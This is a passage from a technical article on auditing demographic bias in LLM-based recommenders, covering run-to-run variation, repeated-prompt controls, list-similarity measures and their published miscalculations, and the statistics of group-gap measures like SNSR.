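Asking the model to rank a given shortlist hides bias in how the candidate items were chosen. In a real job service, another program may draw up the shortlist before the language model sees it. If that program leaves well-paid jobs off women's shortlists, a test that gives men and women identical shortlists will not detect the bias. An open request includes the model's own choice of what to consider, but the results mix unequal treatment with faulty memory of titles. If a service draws up a shortlist and then ranks it, an auditor needs to test both stages.

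Goksu and colleagues used a third method, catalogue-constrained decoding. Their program arranges the tokens of all catalogue titles in a tree and lets the model write only tokens that continue a path through it. After "Toy Story", for example, the model can complete the title of the 1995 film or of *Toy Story 2*, but it can't produce *Toy Story 9*. The model can still choose any title in the catalogue. This method requires control over decoding, which users of ordinary chatbots don't have.

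Before the constraint was applied, 2.1% of the items recommended by the fine-tuned Llama 3 model were outside the catalogue, and almost none of its answers contained exactly ten films. The constraint eliminated the invalid items, but correcting the list lengths took further training. More than 10% of the retrained model's recommendations were repeats, so a list of ten typically contained about nine different films.

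Title format also affected which films the model recommended. Moving "The" to the front made 715 film titles begin with the same token. Across all users, the model recommended 1,859 different films with MovieLens's original titles and 1,606 with the rewritten ones. Part of the difference may come from training, since Goksu and colleagues changed the titles for training too.

### Run-to-run variation

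Even with perfect parsing, the same prompt can produce different lists. Sampling is the obvious cause, but lists can still vary at temperature zero when the model runs on a company's servers. Żatuchin lists rounding in computer arithmetic, the processing of many requests together and differences in hardware among the remaining causes. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a token's score. When two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one the model picks, and every later token may change as well.

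*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much the text of answers overlapped when the same prompts were repeated at temperature zero. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.97 for a small Llama model. At a temperature of 0.7, it fell below 0.52 for both. *MemCode* (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini six times at temperature zero on 1,540 questions about long conversations, and the best and worst runs differed by only 13 correct answers. More individual answers than that can change between runs, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others in the total.

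Those experiments didn't use recommendation lists, so they show only that the variation exists. Goksu and colleagues compared lists of ten films, but they reworded the neutral prompt instead of repeating it. The reworded prompts gave an average similarity of 0.68 to the original, or 0.75 after they had trained the model on varied wording. The lower figure equals the similarity that Deldjoo and Di Noia found for men after stating the user's sex alongside top-rated films. A score of 0.68 can therefore arise without any sensitive attribute, although the models differ, so this doesn't prove that wording explains Deldjoo and Di Noia's result.

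An audit outside recommendation shows what a proper control adds. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that grade call-centre workers. It compared how often a judgement flipped after a change to the case, such as the worker's identity, with how often it flipped when nothing changed:

| Model | Flips after the change | Flips on identical repeats |
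|---|---|---|
| claude-4-sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% |
| claude-3-5-haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% |
| deepseek-r1 | 10.88% | 9.00% |

Given the last column, most of deepseek-r1's flips look like instability, and claude-3-5-haiku shows the clearest evidence of bias. Without that column, deepseek-r1 would look the most biased of the three models.

To judge a neutral-to-sensitive score, an auditor needs to compare two neutral lists for the same user, but the FaiRLLM and CFaiRLLM papers, including the latter's appendix, report no such comparison. Zhang and colleagues rely on greedy decoding, and Deldjoo and Di Noia cite earlier work that found ChatGPT's recommendations consistent over short periods. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues don't make the comparison either, but they come closer by repeating each experiment with three seeds. In their open-request baseline, the gap between combined demographic groups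 averaged 0.037 with a standard deviation of 0.018, so it varied considerably by chance alone.

### A repeated-prompt control

Differences between neutral and female lists may partly reflect variation between runs of the same prompt. Suppose neutral and female lists of ten films have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.68, while two lists from the same neutral prompt have an average similarity of 0.70. These scores correspond to about 8.1 and 8.2 shared films out of ten, so stating the user's gender changed the list by roughly a seventh of a film more than repeating the neutral request did.

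The following protocol puts the comparison on a firmer footing:

1. For each user, send the neutral prompt and each sensitive prompt at least twice. Use the same settings throughout, mix the prompts in random order, and record the model version and date.
2. Run the same parsing and matching code on every answer.
3. For each user $u$, compute $N_u$, the average similarity between that user's neutral lists, and $S_u$, the average similarity between the neutral lists and the sensitive lists. The paired difference is $D_u = N_u - S_u$.
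4. Average $D_u$ over all users. To get a bootstrap interval, draw the same number of users at random with replacement, keep all of each user's lists together, and recompute the average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

Step 1 randomizes the order of requests to guard against drift, since a company can alter its servers without changing the model's version number. If all the neutral requests went out on Monday and the sensitive ones on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like discrimination. The bootstrap draws users rather than individual lists because lists for the same user share a history and aren't independent. With the FaiRLLM template, it draws singers or directors instead of users.

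In the example, the average difference is 0.02. With 200 users and a standard deviation of 0.20 across users, the 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.05, so the data are compatible with no effect. With 2,000 users, the interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.03, and the effect would be distinguishable from zero but still tiny.

Repeating the sensitive prompt as well as the neutral one can reveal a difference that repeating only the neutral prompt misses. For example, the neutral prompt might return list A half the time and an entirely different list B the other half, while the female prompt always returns A. Two neutral lists agree half the time, and so do a neutral and a female list, so $D_u$ averages zero even though women never see B. Replacing $N_u$ with the average of the similarity among neutral lists (0.5) and the similarity among female lists (1) changes the difference to 0.75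 − 0.5 = 0.25.

The number of runs per prompt depends on how much the answers vary. Żatuchin measures reliability as the share of variation in the averages that comes from real differences between prompts. With $n$ runs, it is

$$G = \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{V_{\text{prompt}} + V_{\text{run}}/n},$$

where the two variances describe differences between prompts and between runs of the same prompt. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes $n = 4V_{\text{run}}/V_{\text{prompt}}$ runs, and a small pilot can estimate both variances.

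One or two runs were enough to reliably measure the number of brands mentioned in answers to 250 different questions. For five versions of a single gift question, reliability after five runs was only 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. At face value, that means about 54 runs would be needed, though Żatuchin considers the data too uncertain to set a number. Gemini's answers to the gift question named an average of 11.3 brands for male recipients and 12.9 for female ones, a gap Żatuchin could not distinguish from zero. Prompt pairs in a fairness audit differ by only a word or two, so they resemble the versions of the gift question more than the 250 different questions.

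Żatuchin's company sells a product based on this method, and the paper's first version contained results from synthetic data, which the current version replaces. The formula is standard and doesn't depend on the product or those results. But it applies to conclusions about individual prompts, so an auditor who only wants the average effect over many users can usually gain more by adding users than by running each prompt dozens of times.

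## Measuring how similar two top-k lists are

Once both answers are clean lists, the auditor needs a number for how closely they agree. Several measures exist, and they can give the same two lists very different scores, mainly because they treat order differently.

In the following example, letters stand for films. The neutral prompt returns A B C D E, and two sensitive prompts return these lists:

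- List 1: B A C F G
- List 2: F G C B A

Lists 1 and 2 both keep A, B and C from the neutral list and replace D and E with F and G. List 1 puts the shared films first, with A and B swapped, while list 2 puts them last, in reverse order. Someone who reads only the first two titles would see the same films in list 1 as in the neutral list, but neither of those films in list 2.

In the formulas below, $N$ is the neutral list, $S$ is the sensitive list, and both have $k$ items. Item $v$ has rank $r_N(v)$ in $N$ and $r_S(v)$ in $S$. Each formula scores one pair of lists, and an audit averages the scores over users.

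### Jaccard similarity

In this notation, Jaccard similarity is

$$J = \frac{|N \cap S|}{|N \cup S|}$$

Lists 1 and 2 each share three films with the neutral list, out of seven different films in each comparison, so both score 3/7, or 0.43. The measure ignores order.

Jaccard scores are easy to misread because they aren't proportional to the number of shared items. Two lists of length $k$ with a similarity of $J$ share $2kJ/(1+J)$ items. For lists of ten films, going from ten shared films to nine lowers the score by 0.18, but going from two to one lowers it by only 0.06. One replaced film can therefore look about three times as serious in a model whose lists are stable between runs as in one whose lists vary a lot. Reporting the number of shared films alongside the Jaccard score avoids this.

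A low score also doesn't show why two lists differ, because new prompt wording or run-to-run variation can lower it. *HALF* (2025), a fairness benchmark that borrows Jaccard and PRAG from Deldjoo and Di Noia, nonetheless interprets lower values as a sign that "demographic cues, not user preferences" are influencing the recommendations.

### SERP*

Zhang and colleagues adapted SERP* from the Search Result Page Misinformation Score, which an audit of YouTube used to measure how much misinformation appeared in search results and how prominently. Their version has nothing to do with misinformation. It gives each shared item points for its position in the sensitive list, from $k$ points for first place down to one for last, and divides by the total available:

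$$\text{SERP*} = \frac{\sum_{v \in N \cap S} \left(k - r_S(v) + 1\right)}{k(k+1)/2}$$

With five items, the total is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15. In list 1, B earns 5 points, A earns 4 and C earns 3, which gives 12/15, or 0.80. In list 2, C earns 3, B earns 2 and A earns 1, which gives 6/15, or 0.40.

SERP* therefore distinguishes the two lists, but it uses the neutral list only to check whether an item appears there. A sensitive list of E D C B A, the neutral list in reverse, would still score a perfect 1.

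The score also depends on which list counts as the neutral one. If list 2 were the neutral list and A B C D E the sensitive one, the shared films would occupy the first three places and the score would be 0.80 instead of 0.40. This asymmetry makes some sense in FaiRLLM, which measures how prominently the default recommendations appear once a user states an attribute, but not in a direct comparison between a list for a woman and a list for a man, since neither is the default. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), the paper behind the Python library LangFair, computes the score in both directions and takes the lower one.

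### PRAG*

Zhang and colleagues based their third measure on the Pairwise Ranking Accuracy Gap, a fairness measure for conventional recommenders. Despite the word "gap", a higher PRAG* means that the lists are more alike. It considers every pair of items in the sensitive list and counts the pairs that the neutral list puts in the same order:

$$\text{PRAG*} = \frac{\#\{(v,w) : v \in N,\ r_S(v) < r_S(w),\ r_N(v) < r_N(w)\}}{k(k-1)/2}$$

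Here $v$ and $w$ are both in the sensitive list, and an item missing from the neutral list has an infinite rank there. Five items form ten pairs. For list 1, they work out as follows:

- B before C and A before C match the neutral order, for two points.
- B, A and C each come before F and G, which the neutral list lacks. Because F and G have infinite rank, all six of these pairs count as matches.
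- B before A contradicts the neutral order, and F before G earns nothing because F isn't in the neutral list.

The score is 8/10, or 0.80. In list 2, the new films come first and the shared ones are in reverse order, so none of the pairs count and the score is 0.

Six of list 1's eight points come from pairs in which only one film is shared, so PRAG* measures order less than its name suggests. With random histories, Deldjoo and Di Noia found a PRAG* of 0.39 for men, though the lists shared only about three of ten films. Three shared films form only three of the 45 pairs and can add at most 0.07 to the score, so most of the 0.39 probably came from pairs in which a shared film ranked above an unshared one.

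Under this rule, the sensitive list B C D E F would get a perfect PRAG* of 1 because every remaining pair is in the right order, even though the neutral list's top recommendation is gone and a new film has appeared at the end. An auditor who wants to measure order alone can instead take only the pairs in which both items appear in both lists and report the fraction in the same order. That fraction is 2/3 for list 1 and 0 for list 2.

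PRAG* is also asymmetric. If list 2 is the neutral list and A B C D E is the sensitive one, the score rises from 0 to 0.60, because A, B and C now come before D and E, which are not in list 2.

### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) in 2010 for comparing rankings that may go on indefinitely, such as search results. It compares the first item of each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. At each depth $d$, the agreement $A_d$ is the number of items in both top-$d$ lists divided by $d$. RBO averages these agreements, giving less weight to greater depths:

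$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{d-1} A_d$$

The persistence parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1. It can be understood as the probability that a reader, who always looks at the first item, continues from each item to the next. At $p = 0.9$, this reader looks at ten items on average. A lower $p$ makes the score depend more on the top of the list.

A top-k list stops at $k$, so the sum has to stop there too. The weights then no longer add up to 1, and two identical lists score only $1 - p^k$. With $p = 0.9$, that is 0.41 for lists of five and 0.65 for lists of ten. Dividing by the sum of the weights restores a maximum of 1:

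$$\text{RBO}_k = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{d-1} A_d}{\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{d-1}}$$

For the example, the steps are:

| Depth | Weight | Agreement, list 1 | Agreement, list 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Weighted sum | 4.095 | 2.650 | 1.028 |

Dividing each weighted sum by 4.095 gives 0.65 for list 1 and 0.25 for list 2. RBO is the same if the two lists are swapped, so it suits direct comparisons between paired lists.

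Another common correction, extrapolation, assumes that agreement beyond depth $k$ stays at the rate observed at depth $k$. It adds $p^k A_k$ to the truncated sum and also gives identical lists a score of 1. List 1 gets 0.62, close to its rescaled score, but list 2 gets 0.46 instead of 0.25, because extrapolation puts 59% of the weight on agreement at depth five, where both lists have the same agreement. For short lists, an auditor has to report which version they used as well as the value of $p$.

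A few more lists show what each measure misses. All of them are compared with A B C D E, using rescaled RBO:

| Sensitive list | Jaccard | SERP* | PRAG* | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B A C F G | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| F G C B A | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 |
| E D C B A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A B C D F | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.97 |
| B C D E F | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.50 |

The second-to-last list drops only the neutral list's fifth choice, and the last list drops only its top choice. Most users would care much more about losing the top choice, but only RBO gives the two lists different scores.

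### Published scores that contradict their formulas

Several published scores are impossible under the formulas printed beside them, which is a problem for anyone reproducing an audit or comparing a new result with an old one.

In FairGap, Lu and colleagues define the difference between two ten-item lists as 1 minus RBO, with $p = 0.9$. The formula in their appendix truncates the RBO sum without correcting for the missing terms, so identical lists would differ by 0.35. Yet they state that 0 means identical lists, and report average differences as low as 0.074, for Qwen-7B's game recommendations when the user's race changed.

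Their results for other values of $p$ also contradict the printed formula. Under that formula, the smallest possible difference would be 0.11 at $p = 0.8$, 0.35 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.60 at $p = 0.95$. They report 0.267, 0.288 and 0.298 respectively for films recommended by Llama-8B when the gender changed. The code almost certainly rescaled or extrapolated the sum, so the results may well be sound. But if it rescaled, someone who applied the printed formula to the same lists would get 0.54 instead of 0.288, and might conclude that the model had become far less fair.

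The mismatch in FaiRLLM is larger. For ChatGPT's music recommendations, the lists for both body types had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.80 with the neutral lists, but their average SERP* was only about 0.25. Two lists of 20 songs that share 18 have a Jaccard similarity of 0.82. Even if the two new songs were in the top two places, the other 18 would contribute 171 of the 210 points, for a SERP* of 0.81. If all the lists have 20 songs and their average Jaccard similarity is 0.80, their average SERP* cannot be below about 0.77. Lists of only about three songs could produce 0.25, but Zhang and colleagues asked for 20.

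Two errors in the code could together explain the reported averages. Python numbers the items in a list from zero, so a program that puts these numbers straight into the formula gives 21 points for first place and 2 for last, or 230 in total. If it then divides by $2k(k+1) = 840$ instead of $k(k+1)/2 = 210$, identical lists score 0.274, and all the published values are below that. The wrong divisor alone would be a simpler explanation, but it fits less well because identical lists would then score exactly 0.25, and some of the reported averages are higher, up to 0.2546.

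LangFair's documentation gives some support for this explanation. The demonstration in CVS Health's *Recommendation Metrics* gives a SERP score of 0.286 to lists of ten songs that share nine with the neutral lists, but the printed formula can't give less than 0.82 for such lists. The score of 0.286 is 63/220, and 220 is $2k(k+1)$ for ten items. With the same two slips, the maximum score would be 65/220, or 0.295. This is still an inference from the published numbers. Checking the formula for SERP* in process.ipynb, the notebook that performed the fairness calculations, would settle the question. Zhang released it with the code in *FaiRLLM*.

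The wrong constant hardly affects a comparison between groups on SERP* alone, but it distorts comparisons between measures. For race in film recommendations, the range between the highest and lowest group averages (SNSR) was 0.166 on Jaccard, 0.219 on PRAG* and only 0.069 on SERP*. These figures make unfairness look much smaller on SERP*, which weights overlap by position, but if the maximum SERP* score was really 0.274, rescaling raises its range to 0.25, the largest of the three.

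PRAG* has a similar problem. Deldjoo and Di Noia print $k(k+1)$ in the denominator where Zhang and colleagues have $k(k-1)/2$. With ten items, the $k(k+1)$ denominator would limit the score to 45/110, or 0.41, but Deldjoo and Di Noia report values as high as 0.88, so they probably used the original denominator and misprinted it. Sah and colleagues print the same $k(k+1)$ in FairEval.

LangFair seems to use this larger denominator. Its demonstration reports a PRAG of 0.382, which is 42/110, for the lists that share nine songs out of ten. With the denominator of Zhang and colleagues, the score would be 42/45, or 0.93. *Bring Your Own Prompts* describes all of the library's recommendation measures as running from 0 to 1, so a user who gets 0.38 would naturally conclude that two nearly identical lists are very different.

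An auditor can catch all of these errors by comparing a list with itself. If the program returns anything other than 1, the auditor should fix the constant or at least report the actual maximum. The small example in this section is a useful second test because it also checks how the program handles new items and changes of order.

### News and job titles

All four measures treat two items as either the same or different. This works for films and songs, which have fixed titles that a model can reproduce. Rotar and colleagues point out that it doesn't work for news or jobs, because a model asked for suitable headlines or job titles usually makes up its own wording. "Registered Nurse, Night Shift" and "Night Shift RN" describe the same job, but exact matching counts them as different.

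If that happens throughout the lists, every group's similarity to the neutral list falls close to zero. The gap between groups is then also close to zero, so failed matching can be mistaken for fairness.

Rotar and colleagues' solution is BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning. A language model converts each word into a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore pairs every word with the most similar word in the other text, measured by cosine similarity, and averages the results. Rotar and colleagues apply it to the titles at the same rank in each list. If $n_i$ and $s_i$ are the titles at rank $i$ in the neutral and sensitive lists, the overall similarity is

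$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{BERTScore}(n_i, s_i)$$

Comparing titles rank by rank makes the score very sensitive to small shifts. If the letters in the example stood for unrelated jobs, with a score of 1 for the same job and 0 for different jobs, lists 1 and 2 would both score 0.20, because only C keeps its place. A list of F A B C D would score 0 even though it contains four of the five neutral recommendations, because each has moved down by one.

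An alternative is to match each title with the most similar title anywhere in the other list. Rotar and colleagues use this method to compare recommendations with the items a user chose. They average the best-match scores for the recommended titles, do the same for the chosen ones, and combine the two averages. For the neutral and sensitive lists in the example, this method would give both lists 0.60. It tolerates new wording and changes of position, but it no longer detects a change in order.

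A third approach averages the embedding vectors of the titles in each list and takes the cosine distance between the two averages. This embedding distance shows whether the overall subject matter has changed. It ignores order, and averaging can hide differences between the lists. For example, five thrillers and five comedies may have almost the same average as ten comic thrillers.

Semantic scores also need a reference point, because unrelated titles rarely score 0. For example, two lists of jobs with a similarity of 0.50 have little in common if randomly paired job titles average 0.45. An auditor should compute the average for random pairs from the same set of titles and report it.

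A harder problem is that the embedding model may itself be biased. Like the recommender, it learns from human writing and can absorb the same associations. If it places "nurse" and "receptionist" close together partly because writers associate both with women, the measure will understate the change when one replaces the other, which is the kind of substitution the audit is meant to find. Repeating the analysis with a different embedding model is only a partial check, because both models may have learned the same stereotype. A better check is to have people rate the similarity of a sample of title pairs from every group, and see whether the model's errors differ between groups.

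Even an unbiased embedding model measures only how close two job titles are in meaning. "Senior Accountant" and "Junior Accountant" are very similar titles, but a woman who is recommended the junior job where a man is recommended the senior one has a worse list. For jobs, an auditor should compare salary and seniority directly wherever the data allow it.

### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Deldjoo and Di Noia found the smallest gap between men and women with random histories when similarity was measured by Jaccard, but random histories produced a larger gap than top-rated histories on PRAG* (0.051 against 0.038).

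Rotar and colleagues' results contain a similar reversal. They gave Llama 3.1 two versions of an instruction to avoid bias when recommending jobs, one that referred to user characteristics in general and one that named the attribute. The gaps between social roles were:

| Measure | General instruction | Attribute named |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| SERP | 0.194 | 0.320 |
| PRAG | 0.182 | 0.320 |
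| BERTScore | 0.195 | 0.140 |

The general instruction looks fairer on the three measures that require exact matches, and the specific one looks fairer on BERTScore. When a model words job titles freely, the BERTScore result seems more informative, but that measure compares the lists rank by rank, so part of the gap could come from reordering.

An auditor should therefore decide what kind of change matters before looking at the scores:

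| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How many recommendations changed? | Number of shared items, with Jaccard |
| Did the top of the list change? | RBO, rescaled |
| Did the shared items change order? | Fraction of shared pairs in the same order |
| How prominent are the default items for someone who states an attribute? | SERP* |
| Did the content of news or jobs change? | Best-match BERTScore, with a random baseline |
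| Did the jobs get worse? | Salary and seniority |

For films, books and music, the number of shared items and rescaled RBO together cover most of what a user would notice. Both are symmetric, so they work for neutral comparisons and direct pairs. PRAG* is useful mainly for comparing results with earlier audits, and only after checking which denominator those audits used.

The auditor also has to choose the list length, $k$. A change at rank 15 doesn't affect a user who sees only three suggestions on a phone screen. Zhang and colleagues recomputed PRAG* for shorter versions of their 20-item lists and found that the order of the groups mostly stayed the same, which suggests that their group comparisons don't depend on the lower ranks. A new audit should set $k$ to the number of items the product displays, and can repeat the calculation at one or two other lengths to see whether the result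 holds.

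## Measuring unequal shifts across groups

Comparing each sensitive list with its neutral list gives an auditor hundreds of similarity scores for every group. To help decide whether the groups differ, FaiRLLM summarises these scores in two numbers, SNSR and SNSV, which are easier to compute than to interpret. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, complains that researchers often adopt fairness measures without knowing which outputs would get the fairest score. SNSR, for example, gives a perfect score to some outputs that few people would call fair.

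### From group averages to SNSR and SNSV

Suppose an audit uses $M$ neutral prompts and an attribute with $g$ values. Let $s_m(a)$ be the similarity between the neutral list for prompt $m$ and the list for the same prompt with value $a$ added. The average for each group is

$$\bar{s}(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_m(a).$$

SNSR is the range of these averages, and SNSV is their standard deviation:

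$$\text{SNSR} = \max_a \bar{s}(a) - \min_a \bar{s}(a), \qquad \text{SNSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{g}\sum_a \left(\bar{s}(a) - \bar{s}\right)^2},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the group averages. In an invented example, four groups have averages of 0.60, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.46. SNSR is 0.60 − 0.46 = 0.14. The mean is 0.55, so the deviations are 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.09, and SNSV is 0.054. If the averages were 0.60, 0.60, 0.46 and 0.46, SNSR would still be 0.14, but SNSV would rise to 0.07 because no group is in the middle.

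SNSV adds little to SNSR when there are few groups. With two groups, SNSV is exactly half of SNSR, and with four it is between 35% and 50%. The two measures can still rank attributes differently. In Zhang and colleagues' film results, measured by Jaccard similarity, country had a larger SNSR than race (0.193 against 0.166), but race had a slightly larger SNSV (0.062 against 0.060).

### The default-user interpretation

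Zhang and colleagues call the group with the highest similarity the most advantaged and the group with the lowest similarity the most disadvantaged. On this reading, if the neutral list resembles the list for a white fan, the model treats its default user as white. They add that the disadvantaged groups, such as "African" among the continents, mostly match real-world expectations.

The first step in this argument is to infer from a high similarity that the model assumes a particular kind of user. But if a model already assumed that the user was white, adding the word "white" to the prompt should barely change the list. For films, even the race with the most similar lists had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.49, which corresponds to about 13 shared films out of 20, so stating the supposed default user's race replaced about seven films.

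The extra word itself may cause some of that change, which the irrelevant-word control would help to check. If adding "left-handed" also leaves about 13 films in place, the default-user explanation remains plausible. If it leaves 17, the model probably doesn't assume any of the four races. A group's list might also be close to the neutral list because the model has few associations with the word, or because the neutral list is a compromise between everyone's lists that happens to be closest to that group's.

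The conclusion that the default user is better off depends on whether people want the list they would get by stating the attribute. For example, a woman's "female" list may differ greatly from the neutral one. If the female list suits her better, she loses out by keeping her gender private, which is the harm FaiRLLM was designed to detect. If the female list is a set of stereotyped romances, the neutral list is better and she loses out by disclosing her gender. The similarity score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which list needs improving.

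Wu and He (2026), in *FAIDER*, likewise caution that similar lists may not benefit users equally. An auditor can report which group's lists are closest to the neutral list, but needs separate evidence about what users like before calling that group advantaged.

### Zero gaps between very different lists

SNSR can be zero for two lists with nothing in common, as in the earlier example of a man and a woman whose lists keep opposite halves of the neutral list. Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus Jaccard similarity, makes it possible to say exactly how much SNSR reveals. It obeys the triangle inequality, so if $d_M$ and $d_W$ are the distances of the man's and woman's lists from the neutral list, the distance between those two lists satisfies

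$$|d_M - d_W| \le d_{MW} \le d_M + d_W.$$

Averaged over prompts, the left side shows that SNSR is the smallest possible average distance between the lists of the two extreme groups. The gap of 0.166 for race therefore means that the film lists for the races closest to and furthest from the neutral list differ by an average Jaccard distance of at least 0.166. A gap of zero doesn't show whether the two groups' lists differ. In the example, both lists are 0.67 from the neutral list, so the distance between them could be anything from 0 to the maximum of 1.

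The cases below use lists of ten films to compare SNSR with two other measures. The average shift is the mean Jaccard distance between each group's list and the neutral list, and the direct distance is the Jaccard distance between the man's and woman's lists.

| Man's list | Woman's list | SNSR | Average shift | Direct distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as neutral | Same as neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
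| First half of neutral, five new films | Second half of neutral, five other new films | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Ten new films | The same ten new films | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten new films | Ten other new films | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same as neutral | First half of neutral, five new films | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

SNSR is zero in the first four cases, though only the first leaves everyone's recommendations unchanged. The third is harder to judge because men and women get identical lists, but anyone who states their gender gets entirely different films from someone who doesn't.

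Averaging over prompts can also hide differences. Suppose that for fans of action directors, the similarity to the neutral list is 0.8 for men and 0.4 for women, and for fans of romance directors the values are reversed. If half the prompts name each kind of director, both groups average 0.6 and SNSR is zero, although gender made a difference in every prompt. Averaging the absolute gap for each prompt instead gives 0.4. Absolute gaps can't cancel out, so random variation also raises this average, and a comparison with repeated runs of the same prompts is needed to show how much of it is noise.

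### Gaps when every list changes

On Jaccard, SERP* and PRAG*, SNSR can't exceed the highest group average. If adding an attribute to the prompt replaces nearly the whole list for every value of that attribute, SNSR must therefore be tiny, as it is when title matching fails.

Rotar and colleagues found this when they used social roles such as "a college student" as age cues in requests for news. For Gemma 2 with the baseline prompt, SNSR on Jaccard was 0.000 for age and 0.223 for gender. The lists for every social role had almost no titles in common with the neutral lists, whereas the lists for pronouns were much closer to them, so the lower score for age does not mean that Gemma was fairer with respect to age than to gender.

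Rotar and colleagues explain that the low values for age don't show that the models are exceptionally fair. Yet they conclude from the gaps that gender affects news recommendations more than age does. Their similarity scores suggest the opposite, although asking for news "suitable for a college student" may have changed the task as well as the user's apparent age.

Comparing titles by meaning can reveal differences between roles that exact matching misses. For Mistral with the baseline prompt, the age gap in news rose from 0.002 on Jaccard to 0.063 on BERTScore. But a range computed from BERTScore still doesn't show how far the lists moved on average.

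The same problem affects FaiRLLM's film results in a milder form. Mentioning a religion changed the recommendations more than mentioning a gender did, but by similar amounts for each religion. Religion therefore had a smaller SNSR on Jaccard (0.065 against 0.087) and looks like the fairer attribute, even though the highest average similarity for any religion (0.41) was below the lowest for any gender value (0.46). Mentioning a religion left roughly 10 to 12 of the 20 films on the list, and mentioning a gender left 13 or 14.

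This also means a change to the system can improve SNSR by making recommendations less stable for everybody. Reporting the average shift alongside the gap would show when this happens.

### Gaps that arise by chance

SNSR is the highest average minus the lowest, so it is positive unless all the averages are equal. Even if an attribute has no systematic effect, the choice of prompts will make the averages differ slightly. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, since a different set of 500 directors would still give different averages.

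The expected size of a chance gap is approximately

$$E[\text{SNSR}] \approx c_g\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{M}}.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the similarity scores across prompts, and $c_g$ is the expected range of $g$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.13 for two groups, 2.06 for four and 2.85 for eight. The formula includes the correlation ρ because all groups share the same prompts. If the model recalls a director's films poorly, every group's list for that director may be unstable, which lowers all the averages together and leaves the gap unchanged.

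Zhang and colleagues don't report σ or ρ, so the following figures assume values of 0.20 and 0.5:

| Number of groups | Expected chance gap, 150 prompts | Expected chance gap, 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 0.033 | 0.018 |

If the scores were independent across groups, the gaps would be about 40% larger. Under the same assumptions, four groups and 500 prompts would produce a gap above 0.023 only 5% of the time. FaiRLLM's race gap of 0.166 for films is far above 0.023, but its race gap of 0.017 for music is below it and may be due to chance.

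Chance produces larger gaps when each group consists of different people, because the groups don't share prompts and each has only a fraction of the users. This is the case in CFaiRLLM, where Deldjoo and Di Noia had about 150 users per dataset. With σ still at 0.20, the expected gap would be 0.026 for two groups of 75 and 0.10 for six groups of 25. With two groups of 75, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 0.063 between men and women with top-rated histories about 5% of the time. If the split between the sexes were unequal, chance would produce a gap that large more often.

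Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for models that classify people. They simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups. Every measure of spread they tried, including ranges and variances, overstated the true differences, and the overstatement increased as the groups became more numerous and smaller. In FaiRLLM, adding an attribute value doesn't take prompts away from the others, but the range still grows because more averages give more chances of an extreme one. SNSV grows less, so it is the safer choice for comparing attributes with different numbers of values. In the 500-prompt example, the SNSV expected by chance rises from about 0.004 with two groups to 0.006 with eight.

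For the variance between groups, Lum and colleagues correct the overstatement by subtracting the average squared standard error of the group averages. With shared prompts, the auditor should subtract only the part that differs between groups:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{g-1}\sum_a \left(\bar{s}(a)-\bar{s}\right)^2 - \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M},$$

and replace a negative result with zero. With the assumed values, this correction reduces the estimated standard deviation between races from 0.0075 to 0.0040 for music, but only from 0.0715 to 0.0712 for films.

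An ordinary bootstrap interval makes this upward bias worse, because resampling adds a second round of sampling noise. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, none of the 1,000 bootstrap intervals for the variance contained the correct value of zero. Correcting for one round of noise by subtracting the squared standard errors didn't help, but correcting for both raised the share of intervals containing zero to 99.7%. An ordinary bootstrap interval for SNSR that excludes zero is therefore very weak evidence that the groups differ. The signed difference between two groups chosen in advance doesn't have this bias, because noise is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

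A permutation test is another way to check SNSR, and it needs no assumed values for σ and ρ:

1. For each prompt, randomly reassign the groups' similarity scores among the groups.
2. Recompute the group averages and SNSR.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled SNSR is at least as large as the real one.

If that happens 120 times, the p-value is about 0.012. Shuffling within each prompt preserves the correlation between groups. When the groups contain different users, the auditor has to shuffle the users' group labels instead. A significant result may then come from differences in the users' histories.

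FaiRLLM's eight attributes, two domains and three similarity measures produce 48 values of SNSR. If each value were tested separately, we would expect two or three to have p-values below 0.05 even if no attribute had any effect.

### Direct distances and CFR

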